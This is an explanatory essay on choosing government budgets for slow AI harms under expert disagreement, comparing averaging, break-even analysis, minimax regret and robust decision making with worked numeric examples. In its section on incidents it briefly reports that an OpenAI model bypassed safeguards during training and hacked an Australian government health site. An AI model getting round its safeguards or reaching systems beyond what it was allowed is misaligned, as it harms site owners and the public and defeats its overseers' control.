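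The groups expected broadly similar things to happen by 2030 but disagreed about the rest of the century. The sceptics also put a heavier burden of proof on anyone predicting something without precedent. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each side could follow the other's arguments. Participants looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups together, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

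The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less on a question that resembles slow harms. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts is therefore about sudden extinction this century. But the two camps will not agree on everything by 2030, so a ministry that wants to set a budget before then cannot wait for full agreement.

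### Averaging the estimates

Suppose a slow harm will cost either 10 or 200, in invented units. A ministry can spend nothing, spend 10 to halve the loss, or spend 30 to cut it by 90%. The table shows the spending plus the remaining loss.

| Budget | Total cost if the harm is small | Total cost if the harm is large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 10 | 15 | 110 |
| 30 | 31 | 50 |

If p is the chance that the harm is large, the expected totals are

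- 10 + 190p with no spending,
- 15 + 95p with a budget of 10,
- 31 + 19p with a budget of 30.

Spending nothing is cheapest if p is below about 5%. The middle budget is cheapest from there to 21%, and the large budget is cheapest above 21%.

Suppose a sceptical adviser puts p at 2% and a worried one puts it at 30%. A ministry that finds them equally credible and wants the lowest expected cost should use the average, 16%, and spend 10. It would choose the large budget only if it gave the worried adviser more than 68% of the weight, and would spend nothing only if it gave that adviser less than 12%.

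The budget can depend on which average the ministry uses. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which depends on how many times larger one estimate is than another. The institute's two groups gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%, which have an ordinary average of about 10% and a geometric one of about 1.7%. If these were estimates of p, the ministry would spend 10 using the ordinary average and nothing using the geometric one.

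### Break-even analysis

Officials can use *break-even analysis* to avoid settling on a single probability. They calculate how large or likely a harm must be for a measure to repay its cost, then ask whether their advisers think the harm is above or below that threshold. In the example, spending the first 10 is worthwhile if p is above 5%, and spending the next 20 is worthwhile if p is above 21%.

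Disagreement about p affects the budget only when a threshold lies between the estimates. Two advisers who put p at 25% and 90% want the same budget, and two who put it at 6% and 20% also agree with each other on what to spend. Two who put it at 4% and 6% almost agree about p, but the first would spend nothing and the second would spend 10.

Both thresholds lie between the sceptic's 2% and the worried adviser's 30%, so the method won't settle their argument, but it does show what a compromise would cost. Spending 10 costs 3.1 more on average than spending nothing by the sceptic's estimate, and 6.8 more than spending 30 by the worried adviser's. If the ministry spent 30, the sceptic would expect it to be 17.6 worse off than if it had spent nothing. If it spent nothing, the worried adviser would expect it to be 30.3 worse off than if it had spent 30. Both might reasonably settle for the middle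 budget of 10.

RAND has published two studies of AI risk that use this reasoning. The first, from October 2025, uses what RAND describes as a cost-benefit logic for "what must be true" for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger compared possible AI disasters with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. According to Jackson, the plausible costs ran from millions of dollars to billions or more, and even the largest of these incidents would fall well short of a national catastrophe. That range suits a programme aimed at accidents, but slow harms have no single incident to price, so officials would have to calculate the break-even point for a yearly loss.

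The second, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), examines whether a $10 billion research programme could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' discussion page about the study, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

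Some rough thresholds for a programme of that size show how much depends on the harm it is meant to prevent:

| What the programme might prevent | What it must achieve to repay $10 billion |
|---|---|
| One loss of $100 billion | Lower its probability by 10 percentage points |
| One disaster that kills a million people, at $10 million a life | Lower its probability by 0.1 points |
| A certain loss of 0.1% of American GDP a year for ten years | Reduce the loss by about 3% |

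(The last row ignores discounting.) A sceptic who dismisses the disaster entirely could still support the programme because of the third row, which requires only a small effect on a modest loss. The sceptic would, however, have to believe that research into trustworthy AI can reduce such a loss at all.

Experts also disagree about whether safety measures work. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a smaller Delphi study with 24 American experts, who became more sceptical of policy measures over three rounds. People who are more worried about a hazard can accept less effective measures against it. In the worked example, if p is 10%, the expected loss is 29, and the first 10 spent must remove about 34% of that loss to break even. If p is 50%, the expected loss is 105, and removing 10% is enough.

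The method can also be used to judge spending on protection separately from giving up the technology. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), another RAND study, compares a future in which AI only assists people with one in which it acts autonomously. To be worthwhile, forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 would have to bring benefits that the model leaves out, such as safety or a fairer distribution, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. For the United States, with a GDP of about $31 trillion, that is $37 trillion to $87 trillion, thousands of times the $10 billion cost of the safety research programme. Someone could oppose a ban because of these figures and still consider the research cheap.

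Sometimes a disputed probability doesn't affect the decision. In Gan's model, the choice between taking safety compute from customers and taking it from capability research is the same whether the initial chance of catastrophe is 75% or 25%, so people who disagree that much about the danger could still agree on where the compute should come from.

### Minimax regret

A ministry that doesn't trust any probability estimate can still choose a budget using *minimax regret*, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An option's *regret* is the difference between what it costs and what the best option would have cost in hindsight. Officials compare the largest regret each option could produce and pick the option for which it is smallest.

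If the harm turns out small, the best choice was to spend nothing, at a total cost of 10. If it turns out large, the best choice was to spend 30, at a total cost of 50. Subtracting the best total in each case from the earlier totals for that case gives the regrets.

| Budget | Regret if the harm is small | Regret if the harm is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
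| 30 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The ministry should spend 30. At worst it wastes 21, whereas a ministry that spent nothing could end up 150 worse off than necessary.

The sceptical adviser has good grounds to object to this. The large budget has the lowest expected cost only when p is above 21%, and the sceptic thinks it is 2%. If the price rose to 49, minimax regret would still favour the large budget, even though it would have a lower expected cost than the middle one only if p were above 46%. A ministry that uses the rule is therefore acting as someone with a fairly high estimate of p would, without having to defend that estimate.

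The usual defence of minimax regret is that nobody knows p well enough to let the sceptic's estimate of 2% block the spending. This is more persuasive for the loss of human influence over institutions than for lost work, because earlier waves of automation give some guidance about lost work. Gan uses minimax regret to choose a developer's safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, which seems to be the easiest use of it to defend.

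Minimizing the largest regret can lead to a different budget than planning for the worst case. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recommend worst-case planning in national security, whether or not one expects AI to advance quickly. In the worked example, both approaches lead to spending 30. But if the large budget cost 85, its worst total would be 105, slightly below the middle budget's 110, so a worst-case planner would choose it. Its largest regret would be 76, against 5 for the middle budget, because most of the 85 would be wasted if the harm were small. Minimax regret therefore gives some protection against overspending out of fear when a measure is expensive.

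Many recent proposals for "low-regret" policies limit only the regret of preparing for a risk that doesn't materialise. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set five criteria for measures to prepare for AI that automates AI research. One is that a measure must have low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the risk proves unlikely. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises.

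These tests are useful for winning over sceptics, but they don't measure the regret of having done too little. In the example, the middle budget passes easily, with a regret of only 5 if the harm is small, but its regret is 60 if the harm is large. A government that funded only measures everyone could accept might end up with many sensible policies but too little protection.

### Plans that hold up in many futures

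A real hazard could turn out to be any of many sizes, and officials are also unsure how well their measures will work. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes a method for this situation called *robust decision making*. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again. They are looking for a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

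The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California, was an early user of this approach. RAND analysts found that its long-term plan would struggle if rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Managers then knew which conditions to watch for, and they could discuss whether to save more water without first agreeing on the most likely climate.

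Suppose the ministry in the worked example can tolerate a total cost of up to 60. The table gives the largest harm each budget can handle without exceeding that limit.

| Budget | If the measures work as promised | If they work half as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 67 |
| 30 | 300 | 55 |

The large budget looks best only if the measures work as well as expected. If they remove only 45% of the loss, the large budget does worse than spending nothing, because the spending alone uses up half of the 60 the ministry can tolerate. The dispute about the size of the harm had drawn attention away from a more important doubt about whether the money would achieve anything.

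One revision is to spend 10 first, measure the effect, and add the other 20 only if the measures work. If the second stage can make up for the loss, this plan can handle a harm of up to 300 when the measures work and 67 when they don't, so it does at least as well as every fixed budget in both columns. It is weaker if much of the harm becomes permanent during the trial.

This is close to an adaptation pathway, but the trigger would depend on how well the first stage works as well as on how fast the harm is growing. Officials could learn how well retraining works by allocating places by lottery. No equally good test exists for measures to preserve human influence over institutions, so officials might have to buy several kinds of protection against losing that influence and hope that some work.

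Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar thinking to national security. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and to keep its leaders' long-term options open. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is designed to be robust, but properly testing it would require simulating many futures, including some in which the resilience programme failed.

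### The choice of method

With the same two advisers and the same prices, the methods lead to different budgets.

| Method | Budget in the example | What officials must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10 | A weight for each adviser |
| Break-even analysis | No single answer; 10 as a compromise | A view on which side of 5% and 21% the chance lies |
| Minimax regret | 30 | A list of futures |
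| Robust decision making | 10, then 20 more if it works | A list of futures and a tolerable total cost |

A minister could pick the method that supports the budget they already want, averaging the experts' estimates for a small programme or using minimax regret for a large one, and present the result as the work of neutral analysts. The best safeguard is to choose and publish the method before the estimates come in. Break-even analysis is a sensible start because it shows whether the disagreement affects the decision. Minimax regret fits best when a wrong guess would be irreversible and the safety measures are affordable.

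The method depends on how much harm a society is willing to risk, which analysts can't determine. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces accepted risk limits for nuclear and other dangerous systems to Cold War risk analyses. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI, and the paper argues that setting them requires democratic deliberation. For slow harms, a limit might be a maximum share of young people out of work, or a minimum share of official decisions that a person must be able to overrule. Voters can debate these limits more easily than a value for p.

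### Very small chances of very large losses

Any method that multiplies probability by loss is vulnerable to imagined losses so large that even an absurdly small chance of them can outweigh everything else in the budget. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion units counts as an expected loss of 1,000, five times the largest harm in the worked example. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that handing it over has the lower expected loss, even though you think he is almost certainly lying.

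Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate economics in 2009. If the probability of damage falls too slowly as the damage gets worse, the expected loss has no upper limit, and a cost-benefit analysis would support giving up almost anything to avoid the damage. William Nordhaus replied that this happens only under special assumptions about how bad the damage can get and how people value it.

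The official dollar value of a life already loosely limits how much spending a remote risk can justify. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be valued at $3.4 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of that would be worth at most $3.4 million. Such a remote chance begins to dominate a national budget only when analysts also count vast numbers of future people.

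Another response is to ignore any chance below some cut-off. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. For a slow harm, whether the chance fell below the cut-off would depend on the period officials chose. A chance of 1 in 20,000 a year is below Buffon's cut-off, but over 40 years it adds up to 1 in 500, which is well above it.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to slow harms, because few people think their probabilities are tiny. Saeri's panel put the chance of catastrophic inequality and unemployment within five years at 11%, even with practical efforts to mitigate them. The exception is a permanent loss of human influence over institutions, because someone can count the losses to every future generation. A budget is easier to defend if preventing losses to people alive today would justify its cost, at probabilities sceptics would accept, than if it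 depends on counting losses to future generations.

Ignoring probabilities makes the problem worse, because the minimax regret calculation gives every listed future full weight. The example could include a third possible future, with a harm of 10,000, and a fourth budget of 100, which cuts the loss by 99%. Under minimax regret, the ministry should then spend 100 instead of 30, however unlikely the new future is. An official who minimised expected cost would spend 100 only if they gave that future a chance of at least 6%.

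Shortening the list has the opposite effect. If the large harm were 60 instead of 200, minimax regret would favour the middle budget. Whoever writes the list of futures can therefore largely determine the budget. A ministry could let sceptics and worriers each nominate futures, and require a plausible account of how each might come about. But rejecting the far-fetched ones requires judging how likely they are, which brings probabilities back in. Robust decision making is less sensitive to the choice of futures, because one extreme future among thousands counts as only one failure, but analysts still choose the ranges from which the computer draws.

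### Who supplies the estimates

Many of the people who know most about AI have something to gain from how large the hazard is thought to be. A developer may play down a hazard to avoid regulation, or play it up to make its product sound powerful or to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Researchers who study a danger depend on funding for that work.

These interests don't show that an estimate is wrong. Charles Jones argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies economically large action. He is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, but he wrote his papers before the move, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* Jackson's argument for resilience came from a RAND centre that receives gifts from philanthropic funders, several of whom also support AI safety work. RAND says that donors have no influence over its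 findings.

Saeri and colleagues disclose that some experts on their panel may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They kept the answers anonymous and reported only combined results. This prevents well-known experts from swaying the panel, but it also means readers can't check whether company employees answered differently. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

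Some methods are easier to manipulate than others. If nine advisers put p at 4% and a tenth says 100%, the average rises to 13.6% and the ministry spends 10. The median stays at 4%, and the ministry spends nothing. But using the median also means ignoring a lone adviser who is right. With break-even analysis, misstating an estimate affects the decision only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. An adviser who raises 30% to 60% changes nothing, but one who lowers 6% to 4% cancels the programme.

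Ministries could also track advisers' forecasts and give more weight to advisers whose earlier ones came true. This would work fairly well for forecasts of lost work, since labour statistics arrive every month. It would help little with forecasts of catastrophe this century. The institute's two groups mostly agreed about the years to 2030, so ministries could not tell from the accuracy of those forecasts which group was right about the rest of the century.

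### Whether budgets follow analysis or incidents

Ministers may set a budget without using any of these methods. Britain announced new money for AI safety on 24 October 2026, two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics site. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the announcement alongside both incidents.

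The government justified the spending on economic grounds, saying that the country would gain from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain needed the capability to protect its people as AI became more powerful. Neither statement included a probability, an expected loss or an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk.

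Months of incidents probably made it easier to fund plans that departments already had, rather than driving the decision. Officials could hardly have designed the package in the two days after the PHP shutdown, and the AI Security Institute had won a large settlement the year before. The package also paid for a biosecurity laboratory, although the incidents reported alongside it all involved hacking.

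The United States did not increase its spending after the same incidents. Its testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Public anxiety was growing, but the people who controlled the budget had not acted on it.

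Incidents have changed budgets before. Britain and the Netherlands built major flood defences after the North Sea flood of 1953. Chorev and Predd recall that George W. Bush had planned to reduce America's commitments abroad but reversed course after the attacks of September 2001. In each case a single event persuaded people who might otherwise have argued about probabilities for years.

Slow harms produce no such event, so budgets for addressing them depend more on analysis and on officials who accept forecasts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers use modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened.

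A slow harm may still get sudden attention, for example when a large employer replaces thousands of clerks in one week, and the reaction could produce bad policy. The Institute for Progress warns that public anger over AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, and gives this as a reason to prepare now. A ministry that had already published its break-even thresholds could check whether the layoffs had pushed any credible estimate across one of them. If they had, it would have a costed plan ready while voters were still paying attention.
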